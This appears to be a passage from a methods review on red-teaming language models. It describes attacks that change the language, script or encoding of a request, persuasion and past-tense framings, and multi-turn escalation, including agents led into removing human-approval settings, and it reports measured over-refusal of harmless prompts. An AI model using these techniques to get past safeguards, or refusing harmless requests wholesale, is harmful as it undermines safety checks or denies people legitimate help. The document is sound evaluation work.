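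Changing one of the five axes can also change another. An encoded request often needs decoding instructions, which change the task wrapper or the conversational context. A persona in the system prompt changes both framing and context. Some combinations are impossible. For example, a spoken request has no script or spelling. Chang and colleagues rule out impossible combinations in advance, such as an attack that alters the memory of an agent that keeps no memory between tasks.

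They also found that changing one property of an attack can alter others. They used a language model to rewrite 40 attacks so that each had three chosen properties, then ran every new version through their labeling system again. The system accepted 35 on the first attempt and the other five within three attempts. An error in the labeling system could still let a faulty rewrite through, but relabeling the whole prompt after every change is sensible because it can reveal unintended changes.

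### A labeling procedure

These studies suggest the following procedure for prompts that the tester did not write:

1. **Write the decision rule.** Define the plain setting on each axis and say what counts as a departure from it. Allow "unknown" as a value, and say what to do when one axis has two values. Fix the order of the checks as well. Damianakis and Psounis decode any hidden text first, because labelers have to read the decoded instruction to apply the other tests. They also require a quotation from the prompt to support each label, which makes disputes easier to trace.

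2. **Label a sample twice.** Two people should work independently, without seeing the model's replies, so that the outcome doesn't influence which technique they notice. The sample should include plenty of mixed prompts, because a sample of plain requests would make agreement look better than it is. Timm and colleagues had two annotators label 20% of a sample of 600 jailbreak attempts and reported a kappa of 0.80. Their annotators judged whether each attempt had succeeded, which is a different task, but the share is a reasonable starting point.

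3. **Calculate agreement for each axis before any discussion.** In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of attacks on websites, kappa between pairs of experts on a total score was 0.22 to 0.41 at first. It rose to 0.93 to 0.97 after they calibrated their judgments. The later figures show that the experts could settle their differences, but not that a newcomer would reach the same scores.

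4. **Clarify definitions, then split or merge categories.** Maple and colleagues change the structure only when a clearer definition fails to resolve the problem. A tester should split a category if labelers disagree because it contains two different kinds of prompt. If they keep confusing two categories, and the test doesn't need the distinction, the tester can merge them. Higher agreement alone is not a good reason to merge, because agreement tends to rise as categories get broader and would be perfect with only one.

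5. **Relabel everything and check with someone new.** A revised rule can move prompts that nobody had disputed, so the tester should apply it to the whole collection and keep a log of the changes. A person who took no part in the discussions should then label a fresh sample. In the website study, a fourth expert's scores had a correlation-based agreement of 0.85 with the settled scores on the main dataset, but only 0.59 on a second one.

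## Varying language, script and encoding

Surface form, the first of the five axes, covers three kinds of change. Changing the language replaces the words and grammar of a request. Changing the script keeps the words but writes them in other characters, as when someone types Hindi in Latin letters. An encoding, such as a cipher, turns the request into text that the reader has to decode. Some changes fall between these kinds. For example, if look-alikes from another alphabet replace some letters in a word, people can still read it easily, but a model receives different tokens and may have to work out what the word is.

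### One axis or three

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, changed language and script in separate steps. They gave models 296 harmful requests, each with a link to a web page that would help carry it out, and recorded how often the models chose to open the page. On average, four older commercial models opened it for 39.1% of the requests in English, 43.4% in Hindi written in Devanagari, its usual script, and 69.7% in the same Hindi written in Latin letters. Chinese followed the same pattern, with 43.9% in characters and 74.4% in Latin letters. Most of the difference from English therefore appeared when the script changed, and a tester who recorded only "Hindi" would miss it. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese in Latin letters leaves out information that the characters carry, so some requests probably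 also became harder to understand.

Results are similar for Bangla on a different task. In *BanglaShield* (2026), six models rated how harmful a set of prompts was. They labeled 47.0% of the unsafe prompts as safe when the prompts were in Bangla script and 63.4% when they were in Latin letters. In *Script Gap* (2025), models sorted health messages in Indian languages by urgency. They performed 8.6% worse on average when the messages were in Latin letters, although their written reasoning usually captured the symptoms correctly. Both results suggest that script can affect a model's decisions even when the language stays the same, though neither task involves refusing a request. This variation also occurs in ordinary use. One maternal health organization in *Script Gap* received 56% of its messages in Latin letters.

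A test can't separate the effects of script and language if the two always change together. *TukaBench* (2026) found that models handled most African languages better when more training data existed for them, but Amharic was an exception. The researchers suspect this is because tokenizers split its script inefficiently. However, Amharic was the only language tested with a non-Latin script, so another feature of the language could equally be responsible. Testing the same Amharic prompts in Latin letters would help show whether the script is the cause.

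*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) compared four ways of changing 385 harmful requests, using 18 languages and three small open models. The four versions were a translation, a translation passed back and forth through English, a translation in another script, and a code-switched version, which mixes two languages in one message. The attack success rate for translations was higher in languages with less training data. The rate for changes of script depended mainly on the language's usual script, and the rate for code-switching varied less between languages.

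These patterns are a reason to treat the changes separately, but the rates themselves are less reliable. Ifebi and colleagues counted any coherent reply that wasn't a refusal as a success and judged coherence by language, characters and length, so a model that had misunderstood the request could easily be counted as a success. One result also suggests a fault in the conversion or the scoring. Yoruba already uses Latin letters, so converting it to Latin script should at most remove some accents, yet on Qwen2.5-7B the success rate was 75% for the translation and zero for the converted version.

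Testers who use code-switched prompts should record which words change language and which language supplies the grammar, as well as the languages involved. Ifebi and colleagues translated only the words that made each request harmful and left the rest in English, whereas people who mix languages do so throughout a message. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) tested ordinary question answering in 16 language pairs. Performance fell by about 11% on average, but models did better when the mixing was denser. They also did better on sentences built on English grammar, while native speakers found sentences built on the other language's grammar more natural.

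Overall, the evidence favors recording language, script and encoding as three separate values under surface form. A tester can then hold two fixed and vary the third. Some combinations are impossible, since a cipher defined on the Latin alphabet can't encode Devanagari, but testers can easily note these in advance.

### Languages

In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) sent 100 harmful requests to four small open models in English and in Somali. The system prompt was in English for both languages and told the model to be helpful, harmless and honest. A language model sorted the replies into refusals, harmful answers and unclear replies, which included incoherent text and text in the wrong language. Dahir later added 50 harmless Somali prompts and labeled the replies to them by hand.

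| Model | Harmful English: refused | Harmful Somali: refused | Harmful Somali: complied | Harmful Somali: unclear | Harmless Somali: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 60% | 10% | 30% | 4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 71% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 7% | 12% | 81% | 0% |
| Aya-23-8B | 83% | 5% | 4% | 91% | 34% |

Refusal rates were between 0.83 and 1.00 in English and between 0.05 and 0.60 in Somali. The share of Aya's replies that were harmful fell to 4% in Somali, because Aya hardly ever produced a usable answer. Counting every reply that isn't a refusal as harmful would instead show a rise from 17% in English to 95% in Somali. Aya also refused harmless Somali prompts more often than harmful ones (a harm gap of about −0.29), although the two sets of prompts weren't matched.

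Gemma gave helpful replies to 32% of the harmless Somali prompts, and the other three models did so for 2% or less. Somali is therefore a meaningful test of refusal only for Gemma, and the evidence for Gemma is limited. Nine of the 30 Somali replies labeled as harmful answers were coherent Somali passages, all from Gemma. Dahir alone translated the prompts, checked the labels and wrote the harmless set, so no second Somali speaker has confirmed the results.

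More capable models understand more of what they read, and the risk is more serious for them. Nawal and colleagues asked their models to summarize each translated request in English. Small open models identified the goal of 10.0% of the requests in Igbo, a Nigerian language with little training data, while the commercial models identified 73.5%. The commercial models also opened the harmful page 73.3% of the time when the request was in Igbo, compared with 39.1% in English. When the user asked for a harmless summary, they opened the page about 95% of the time in both languages, so the increase was limited to harmful requests. If declining to open the page counts as a refusal, the gap in refusal rates between harmful and harmless requests fell from 56.5 percentage points in English to 22.0 in Igbo.

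A tester also has to specify which part of the exchange changes language. Nawal and colleagues separately varied the language of the request, the web page and the required reply. Translating only the page did not consistently increase harmful replies. When four commercial models had to answer in the page's language instead of English, the rate of harmful replies to the same requests rose from 50.3% to 57.4%. Under the five axes, the page belongs to conversational context and only the language of the request is surface form, so a test that translates everything at once varies more than one axis.

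#### Languages left out of training

The rates above come from assumed shifts, but Neuwinger and colleagues created a known one by giving three existing models extra safety training in 44 languages. They then tested the models in 60 languages, using harmful requests that differed from those in the training. Average attack success in the 16 languages left out of the extra training fell from 11.0–16.0% to 2.1–3.3%. It ended at most 1.2 percentage points higher than in the trained languages.

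This is good but qualified evidence that refusals can carry over to new languages. Several held-out languages have close relatives in the training set, such as Bosnian, which is very similar to Croatian and Serbian. Relatedness can't be the whole explanation, because Basque and Georgian have no close relatives there and still ended below 2% on Apertus-8B. The developers of the original models may also have included some of these languages in their safety training.

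Some languages did not follow the averages. Attack success on Apertus in Zulu, a held-out language, fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%. On Olmo-3-7B it rose from 5.8% to 23.1% in Amharic, even though Amharic was in the training set. Olmo also refused many more harmless prompts, with the share rising from 0.3% to 45.1% in Swahili, another training language. Some of the apparent gain in safety therefore came from refusing more prompts, whether harmful or not.

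Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, obtained a similar result with less training data. They trained two reasoning models in six languages, rewarding replies that agreed with the safety judgment in the model's own reasoning, and tested the models in four other languages. Attack success in those four languages fell from 23.5% to 1.3% on Qwen3-8B and from 9.4% to 5.6% on Gemma4-12B. Swahili, which started at 62.9%, accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement on Qwen.

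Their method updates only selected parameters, and for comparison they trained a version of Qwen with randomly chosen ones. The two versions had nearly the same average attack success rate, 1.6% and 1.9%, but on XSTest, a test of over-refusal, the version with random parameters refused 52.0% of the harmless prompts and the other refused 6.4%. Because XSTest is in English, it is still unclear how often either version refuses harmless prompts in the unseen languages.

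### Encodings and the harm gap

If a model refuses nearly all harmful requests in a cipher, it may have recognized the harm, or it may refuse every request in a cipher. The harm gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on matched harmless ones, distinguishes these cases. The gap is 1 for a model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless one, and 0 for a model that refuses everything or nothing.

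Zhang and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes. In the encoded condition, they replaced part of the text with look-alike letters and placed the result in a fixed template that mentioned the encoding.

| Model | Harmful refused: plain | Harmful refused: encoded | Harmless refused: plain | Harmless refused: encoded | Harm gap: plain | Harm gap: encoded |
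|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | +0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.30 | +0.81 | +0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.48 | +0.79 | +0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.63 | +0.37 | +0.28 |

On harmful encoded requests alone, the four models score about equally, from 0.91 to 0.99, with Llama highest. Results on the harmless requests show that Llama had stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, while Qwen still mostly did. Some developers might reasonably want a model to refuse all encoded text, since few people have an honest reason to send it, but they would still need to know whether their model refuses all of it or mainly the harmful requests.

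Studies should report the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests as well as the gap between them. Mistral's gap fell by only 0.09, which looks like stability, but both rates rose by more than 0.5, so a model that had answered most harmful requests now refused most harmless ones.

This study also defines "refused" broadly. The language model that graded the replies was instructed to count a reply as a refusal if it only repeated the request or was irrelevant. Two other models checked a sample and classed 49% and 63% of the supposed refusals as replies of this kind. For the look-alike letters, excluding replies that repeated the request hardly changed the gaps, but irrelevant replies remain in the count. Some of the apparent over-refusal may therefore be a failure to give a sensible answer. Zhang and colleagues also looked inside the models for signs that they still detected the harm,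 but withdrew that result.

#### Separating the template from the characters

The encoded prompts differ from the plain ones in two ways, because they have both altered letters and a template. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues added a third condition, with the template around unaltered text. The total loss in the harm gap then splits into two steps:

(plain gap − encoded gap) = (plain gap − template-only gap) + (template-only gap − encoded gap)

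In a fresh run on Llama, the gap was +0.83 for plain text, +0.16 with the template alone and −0.01 with the encoding. The template accounted for 0.67 of the total drop of 0.84, and changing the characters accounted for the other 0.17. With the template alone, Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 0.10 to 0.83.

| Model | Plain gap | Template-only gap | Encoded gap | Loss at the template step | Loss at the character step |
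|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.83 | +0.16 | −0.01 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.82 | +0.80 | +0.55 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Tülu-3-8B | +0.80 | +0.52 | +0.43 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.36 | +0.48 | +0.27 | −0.12 | 0.21 |

On Qwen, the characters caused the loss, and the template made almost no difference. The smaller values, such as Tülu's character step and Mistral's template step, could be due to chance, given 100 requests per condition.

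The split between the template's effect and the characters' effect depends on adding the template first. Zhang and colleagues did not report encoded text without a template, so we don't know how much harm the characters would do on their own. On Llama, the template had already removed most of the gap, which left little for the characters to remove. The template-only prompt is also slightly odd, since it refers to an encoding that isn't there. A tester could check whether that matters by trying a template that doesn't mention an encoding.

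#### Other encodings and stages of training

Results for one encoding may not hold for another. Zhang and colleagues tried seven encodings, and only two passed their checks on more than one model. The second of these replaces ordinary letters with bold ones from a set of mathematical symbols. Under this encoding, Llama's gap in refusal rates between harmful and harmless requests was +0.18 instead of 0.00, and Qwen's was +0.77, close to its level on plain text. Mistral refused every request, harmful or harmless, but it could not read the symbols, so its gap of zero doesn't show whether it recognizes harm.

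Tülu 3's developers published a version of the model after each stage of training, so Zhang and colleagues could follow the same model over time. The stages are, in order, supervised fine-tuning on example replies, training on preferences between replies, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

| Measure | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
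|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harm gap | +0.55 | +0.79 | +0.80 |
| Encoded harm gap | +0.20 | +0.29 | +0.46 |
| Difference between the two | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Encoded harmful requests refused | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

From the first stage to the last, the encoded gap improved by 0.26, almost entirely because the model refused fewer harmless requests. A test using only harmful requests would have shown refusals falling from 0.99 to 0.94, which might have looked like a slight loss of safety. The plain gap improved by nearly the same amount, so the shortfall between plain and encoded requests barely changed.

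### Controls to run

A tester needs to check whether the model understood the request, by asking for a summary of it, and whether the model could have answered, by giving it harmless tasks in the same form. Both checks matter because a non-harmful reply may not be a refusal. Nawal and colleagues checked non-harmful replies from small models that had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, and found that 40.0% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% cited language difficulties or failed to give a usable answer.

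A model may understand a prompt less well in another language even when the translation is accurate. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), a grading model rated 99.7% of translated jailbreak prompts as keeping their intent. Yet when Llama-3.1-8B didn't refuse, its replies scored 51 out of 100 for harm in other languages, compared with 73 in English. The researchers attribute this to the model following long role-play stories less competently outside English. They also warn that a fixed limit on reply length cuts off more replies in scripts that need more tokens, which makes those replies look less harmful than they would have been if complete.

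A model with tools can be unsafe even when it understands requests poorly. In Nawal and colleagues' test, the small models understood few of the Igbo requests, but about half of their replies after opening the page were harmful because the page supplied the material. In that setting, testers should report harmful replies even where comprehension is low, without attributing them to a cause.

Harmless test requests should cover the same topics as the harmful ones and go through the same change of language, script or encoding. Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers on transformed prompts and found only one that reported how often models refused harmless prompts in the same form. The tester should also measure comprehension on both sets, since a model might refuse harmless requests more often just because it decodes them less well. On the look-alike letters, Tülu decoded 0.78 of the harmless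 requests and 0.88 of the harmful ones, a difference too small to explain its gap of +0.45. The other three models decoded both kinds about equally well.

Both sets also need a plain-text version. In an early analysis without one, Zhang and colleagues saw Tülu refuse fewer harmless encoded requests at each successive stage and interpreted this as recovery from the encoding. Most of the drop was a general decline in refusals that also appeared in plain text.

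Any test that adds instructions, worked examples or an announcement to the altered text should also include a template-only condition, which puts the same additions around unaltered text. An encoding needs one such condition for each set of prompts.

Translation usually has no template, but it can alter the wording, and translating the text back helps to estimate that effect. Nawal and colleagues translated their Igbo requests back into English and ran them again on the commercial models. The models opened the harmful page for 50.0% of these requests, compared with 39.1% for the original English and 73.3% for the Igbo. Changes in wording might account for about a third of the increase from English to Igbo. This estimate is rough because the second translation can introduce new errors or correct errors from the first.

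## Varying the framing of a request

Framing is the purpose, speaker or story given for a request. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) models a prompt as X = S(G, F), where the goal G and the framing F are both hidden. To vary framing cleanly, a tester changes F and keeps G the same. This is harder than changing the language, because people with different purposes usually want different things, so a new purpose or story can easily change the goal too.

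The table applies five kinds of framing to the hiring request.

| Kind | The hiring request after the change | How the request itself may change |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | The manager says the filter is for a discrimination audit | Helping may be legitimate for that purpose |
| Claimed authority | The manager says a director has approved the filter | Approval can make some actions permissible, though not this one |
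| Fiction and role play | The manager asks for a scene in which a recruiter sets the filter | A scene doesn't need working settings |
| Tense | The manager asks how recruiters used to hide women's applications | The question may be about history |
| Tone and register | The manager writes in slang, or in technical terms | Technical terms may call for a more precise answer |

Tense, tone and register fit the definition of framing only loosely, because they change the wording and at most hint at a purpose or speaker, as when technical terms suggest an expert. The comparison of published schemes put slang under surface form for this reason. These changes can go under either framing or surface form if the tester records them separately.

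### Testing whether the harm stayed fixed

A framing that changes the request can also change the correct response, as with the auditor. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. From prompts that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, Jordan selected 265 cases that asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. A rewritten version of each asked for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the 265 rewritten prompts on all four attempts, compared with about 29 expected if the rewriting had made no difference.

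Refusals almost disappeared after this rewriting, but the models had received a different and milder request, so calling it a change of framing would be misleading. The original prompts also came from collections of harmless and controversial prompts, not clearly harmful ones. Jordan has not yet run a control that rewords the prompts but still asks for usable content, so rewording alone may explain some of the effect.

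Researchers have published two kinds of check. In *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* (2025), a language model matches each disguised prompt to the original request from a list of 22. It chose correctly 86.59% of the time. Each request on the list represents a different category of harm, so the model can succeed by recognizing the topic. Jordan's rewritten prompts would probably pass this check. *DARWIN* (2026) uses a stricter rubric that compares the action requested, the intended outcome and any essential targets or constraints. A prompt can use a fictional setting, but it fails if it switches to prevention, criticism or general discussion, or if the case is unclear.

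A fuller test can combine these ideas:

1. Check that the policy being tested requires a refusal of the plain request. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" prompts from one category used by Chu and colleagues, and found one clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two clear non-violations.
2. Compare the plain and framed prompts using the *DARWIN* rubric.
3. Label what a fully cooperative answer to each version would provide, without looking at the other version. Jordan used two labels, one for usable content and one for explanation or opinion. One pair of language models agreed on 92.0% of a broad set of prompts, but another pair agreed on only 75.9% of the cases where models wavered, so people should review borderline prompts.
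4. Assume that what the user says is true, and ask whether the policy still requires a refusal. The discrimination audit may fail here, and the director's approval passes.
5. Grade the replies against the plain request. A reply that would be useless to someone who had made the plain request suggests that the framing changed the request, or that the model lacked the ability to fulfill it.

If a framed prompt fails any of the first four steps, the tester should also drop its plain version, because otherwise the two success rates would be measured on different sets of requests.

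The fifth step matters because framed prompts often produce replies that only look harmful. Xie and colleagues found that some replies to persuasive prompts contained a list that looked like an answer but did not fulfill the request. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) scores replies on relevance, factual correctness, the order of steps and practical potency. It reclassifies a substantial share of the successful jailbreaks in existing benchmarks as invalid.

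### The 2026 audit of 20 styles

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 systems on all 20 SORRY-Bench rewritings. Nine were separate models, and the other eight were four sizes of Qwen3, each run with reasoning mode on and off. The benchmark's judge, a small fine-tuned language model, classified whether each reply fulfilled the harmful request. The table gives the percentage of requests fulfilled for eight systems, and its last column gives the highest rate for any single style.

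| Model | Plain | Writing styles | Persuasion | Ciphers | Translation | Worst style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0 | 19.3 | 17.0 | 4.7 | 9.8 | 26.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2 | 19.9 | 45.1 | 0.8 | 9.1 | 57.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2 | 23.6 | 47.9 | 0.8 | 7.1 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.1 | 24.1 | 82.8 | 1.4 | 18.3 | 91.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.2 | 34.2 | 88.4 | 2.5 | 20.6 | 94.3 |
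| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.6 | 39.0 | 88.0 | 1.8 | 41.3 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 58.6 | 61.9 | 97.1 | 0.9 | 32.6 | 98.0 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 83.0 | 87.7 | 97.1 | 6.9 | 25.9 | 98.0 |

Qwen2.5-1.5B fulfilled the smallest share of plain requests, below all three commercial models, but it fulfilled 91.5% of requests under misrepresentation, a persuasion technique in which the user gives a false account of who they are or what they want. Eight of the nine models outside the Qwen3 family did worst on a persuasion technique, while the ninth, GPT-5.5, did worst on slang.

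Testing more styles tends to raise the highest rate, so the highest of 20 rates is comparable only between models tested on the same styles. The plain rates may also come from runs with different decoding or judging settings, so the exact size of each increase is uncertain. A 78-point increase is too large for sampling error to explain, but it could include cases where the persuasive version asked for something milder.

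#### How the scoring treats ciphers

The low cipher rates do not show that models are safest against ciphers. Latif and colleagues applied the matching decoder to every reply to an encoded prompt, even if the reply was not in that cipher. A harmful answer in ordinary English would therefore become gibberish, which the judge would score as unfulfilled, just like a refusal or a failure to read the prompt. A milder version of this problem affected translated prompts, because the researchers translated only the first 3,000 characters of each reply back into English.

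The judge read replies to the writing and persuasion styles unaltered, so those two families are easier to compare with each other than with the ciphers and translations. The scoring also distorts the overall averages. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 21.0% across all 20 styles, slightly below its rate on plain requests, but about 35% without the ciphers and translations.

The results also depend on the judge. The benchmark's judge counted 23.2% of Opus 4.8's replies to the plain requests as fulfilling them, while a different language model judged 5.5% of the replies unsafe. Under the second judge, all three commercial models did better than Qwen2.5-1.5B, though Opus 4.8 only barely.

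Training can reduce some of this weakness. Latif and colleagues gave VibeThinker-3B extra safety training on 30 prompts, and its worst rate fell from 58.8% to 23.4%. The training used a system prompt with instructions to refuse harmful requests in fictional, educational and role-play framings, so the experiment did not test framings the developers had failed to anticipate. The researchers did not run a separate over-refusal test, so the model may also refuse more harmless requests.

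### Persuasion since 2024

Zeng and colleagues published a taxonomy of forty persuasion techniques in 2024 and showed that persuasive paraphrases made attacks more successful. Xie and colleagues drew on this taxonomy for SORRY-Bench. In their tests of eight models that year, individual techniques raised fulfillment rates by 0 to 67 percentage points. GPT-4o fulfilled 30% of plain requests and about 90% of persuasive ones.

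GPT-5.5's rate on the same five techniques was 17.0%, which suggests a large improvement at OpenAI, although the two studies used different releases of the benchmark. Some of the improvement may come from outside the model. For 20.7% of plain SORRY-Bench requests, GPT-5.5 returned nothing or OpenAI's filter blocked the exchange. The audit counted all of these as safe in its separate unsafe-rate measure.

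Paraphrasing changes the request along with its framing, so it is a weak way to hold the request constant. A tester can instead leave the request unchanged and add a sentence around it, as Bonás and colleagues did with social pressure. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach, using seven principles of persuasion from social psychology to ask three reasoning models for help making six regulated substances. Each persuasive prompt had a control of similar length, tone and context that left out the principle. Across 126,000 conversations, the models complied 35.3% of the time with the controls and 51.3% of the time with the persuasive prompts.

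One of the seven principles requires an earlier exchange in which the model agrees to an easier request, so it changes the conversational context as well as the framing. Without this principle, the average increase is about 12 points instead of 16. The researchers chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so the effect may be smaller for requests that models refuse firmly.

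The control prompts were requests for the same substances without the persuasion principles, yet average compliance ranged from 19% to 57% depending on the control. A supposedly neutral scene or format can therefore affect compliance as much as the persuasion does, so persuasive prompts need matched controls, just as encoded prompts need a template-only condition.

Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles, because the effects depended heavily on the wording of each one. Jordan's study supports this warning. It tested the door-in-the-face technique, in which a person makes a large request, is refused, and then asks for less. Zeng and colleagues wrote the technique as a single message with no refusal, and it came near the bottom of their ranking. Jordan carried out the full exchange, using requests for critical opinions about institutions. Compliance with the smaller request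 rose by 36.5 points on Claude Opus 5 and fell by 23.0 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Stated purposes

A stated purpose can affect how a model responds to harmless requests as much as to harmful ones. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tasks that ranged from explaining a software flaw to writing a working attack. It put one of four purposes before each task: coursework, defending a company, an authorized security test or benchmarking. The correct response depended only on the task's risk, so a good reason never made a risky task acceptable. Some security professionals would object to that policy, but it gives the scorer a clear rule.

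Three of the five models hardly changed. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every risky task under every framing, but the share of safe tasks it helped with fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%. GPT-5.6 Terra became less cautious, and the share of risky tasks it refused fell from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%. The framing test used only 50 tasks, so the smaller differences may be noise.

In the study's main runs, which used no framing, 99.5% of the refusals by commercial models came from the provider's content filter or a switch to another model. A tester who sees a framing effect in a commercial system should therefore check whether the filter or the model changed its response.

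### Tense

In 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether refusal training generalizes to the past tense. Trying up to 20 past-tense rewordings of each harmful request raised attack success on GPT-4o from 1% to 88%. Some of that increase comes from the number of attempts, but the result became a standard example of how a small grammatical change can defeat refusals.

*PAST2HARM* (2026) attributes the weakness to safety data that consists mostly of refusals of present-tense requests, which would make it a case of mismatched generalization. This is plausible but assumes that the past-tense version has the same meaning. A question about how people once did something can be a request for history, and Jordan's results show how readily models answer when a request moves from instructions to explanation. Testers can separate the two explanations by grading whether replies to the past-tense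 version provide what the plain request asked for. *PAST2HARM* includes paired present- and past-tense requests suited to this comparison. The 2026 audit doesn't update the 2024 figure, because none of SORRY-Bench's 20 styles changes the tense.

### One axis or several

The results suggest that framing is not a single axis, because models that resisted one kind of framing did not consistently resist the others. In the 2026 audit, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had nearly the same rate on writing styles (19.3% and 19.9%) but very different rates on persuasion (17.0% and 45.1%). In the 2024 tests, role play raised GPT-4o's rate only from 30% to 35%, far less than persuasion did. Mistral-7B's rate rose from 67% to 97% under role play and to about 83% under persuasion. Differences in how much each rewriting changed the request may explain part of this variation. But all the models received the same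 rewritings, so those differences can't easily explain why role play had a smaller effect than persuasion on GPT-4o and a larger one on Mistral-7B.

A tester should therefore record at least four values under framing: the stated purpose, the claimed speaker, the story, and the wording, which covers tense, tone and register. Persuasion doesn't need a separate value, because its techniques mostly work through the purpose and the speaker. The four values need different checks, because a purpose or a speaker can change what the policy permits, whereas a story or a change of tense is more likely to change what a cooperative answer would contain. A study that tests only role play should report its result for role play, not for framing in general.

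## Varying conversational context and length

The conversational context around a request can be a one-line system prompt or a year of attached emails. A tester can vary at least five parts of this context. In the table, the manager asks for the hiring filter in the same words every time.

| Part | What the tester sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | How many messages come before the request | Ten exchanges about staff rotas come first |
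| Total length | How many tokens the whole input contains | The manager pastes in a long staff handbook |
| Content of the history | Whether earlier material is neutral, related to the request, or shows the assistant complying with something similar | The earlier exchanges are about recruitment |
| Position | Where the request sits in the input | The request comes before the handbook instead of after it |
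| Speaker | Whether the material comes from the system prompt, the user or a tool | A file search returns the handbook |

Testers need to take particular care when varying the speaker, because the change can alter the correct response. The company that deploys an assistant usually writes the system prompt, so a statement there carries more authority than the same statement from a user, and text returned by a tool carries very little. A tester can safely move a handbook from one speaker to another, but moving a director's approval may change what the policy permits. Lumen-bench's two system prompts also varied the conversational context, but they differed only in content, with the speaker unchanged.

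### What multi-turn tests change

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured how safety changes over a conversation. They gave three open models two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, classified 85–100% of first replies as safe, 38–61% of sixth replies and 15–44% of fifty-first replies.

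Salmani and Lewis wanted to isolate the effect of conversation depth, but other things changed with it. By the fifty-first reply, the input was much longer, the simulated user had applied much more pressure, and the history contained the model's own earlier concessions. The classifier generally rated the simulated user's messages as safer later in the conversation, while the assistant's replies continued to get worse. This suggests that the replies depend on the history as well as the latest message. This evidence is weak, as the researchers acknowledge, because a user can pursue a harmful goal in wording that the classifier labels safe.

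Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, built a much larger test, with 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns covering 2,665 harmful goals. They trained language models to write the conversations, tried the results on several target models, kept the ones that often succeeded, and retrained the writing models on those. On a single attempt, the attack success rate on GPT-4.1-mini was 74.8% when judged by Llama Guard and 80.4% when judged by GPT-4o-mini. On a small DeepSeek model, the rates were 83.3% and 26.6%. Neither DeepSeek figure is reliable, because in a human check of that model's replies, Llama Guard flagged 60% of the harmless ones and GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the human labels only 13.4% of the time.

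Song and colleagues also compared their conversations with single prompts that had the same harmful goals, and found that the conversations' advantage grew with the number of turns. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of turns, since a different attack generator wrote the single prompts and the conversations were chosen for the benchmark because they had already succeeded. The largest reported gain, 44.8 percentage points, comes from the categories where single prompts did worst, and single prompts would probably have done better in some of those categories if they had been measured again.

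*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tested models that edit files in a simulated office. The benchmark has 157 scripted chains of 4 to 20 turns. Most begin with harmless edits and later include a risky request, such as removing the need for human approval from a configuration file. An attack succeeds only if the file ends up in a specified unsafe state. The success rate across nine models was 44.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the highest, at 92.9%. The models rejected only five of 1,020 harmless requests in the control chains, so blanket refusal doesn't explain the low rates.

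Bisconti and colleagues varied when the risky request arrived. Success was lower when it came in the first turn than when it came later, and highest between turns 3 and 10. However, they used different scenarios at different positions instead of moving the same request, and the scenarios varied greatly in difficulty, with average success by category ranging from 31.5% to 93.3%. Many chains also mention deadlines or a superior's instructions before the risky request, which changes the framing. The pattern also differed between models. GPT-5.3 Codex had a success rate of 23.1% overall but 72% on chains that escalated slowly, while Devstral 2512 failed every time on two kinds of chain where the risk came early.

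An average over many attacks can also make a narrow effect look general. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed single-turn and multi-turn versions of attacks on an agent that makes payments. In one attack category, unauthorized transfers rose from 1 in 2,184 single-turn attempts to 112 in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. In the category with the next largest count, they rose only from 5 to 13, out of more than 17,000 attempts in each version. Reporting each category separately would show readers whether the extra turns helped across categories.

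### Scoring a conversation

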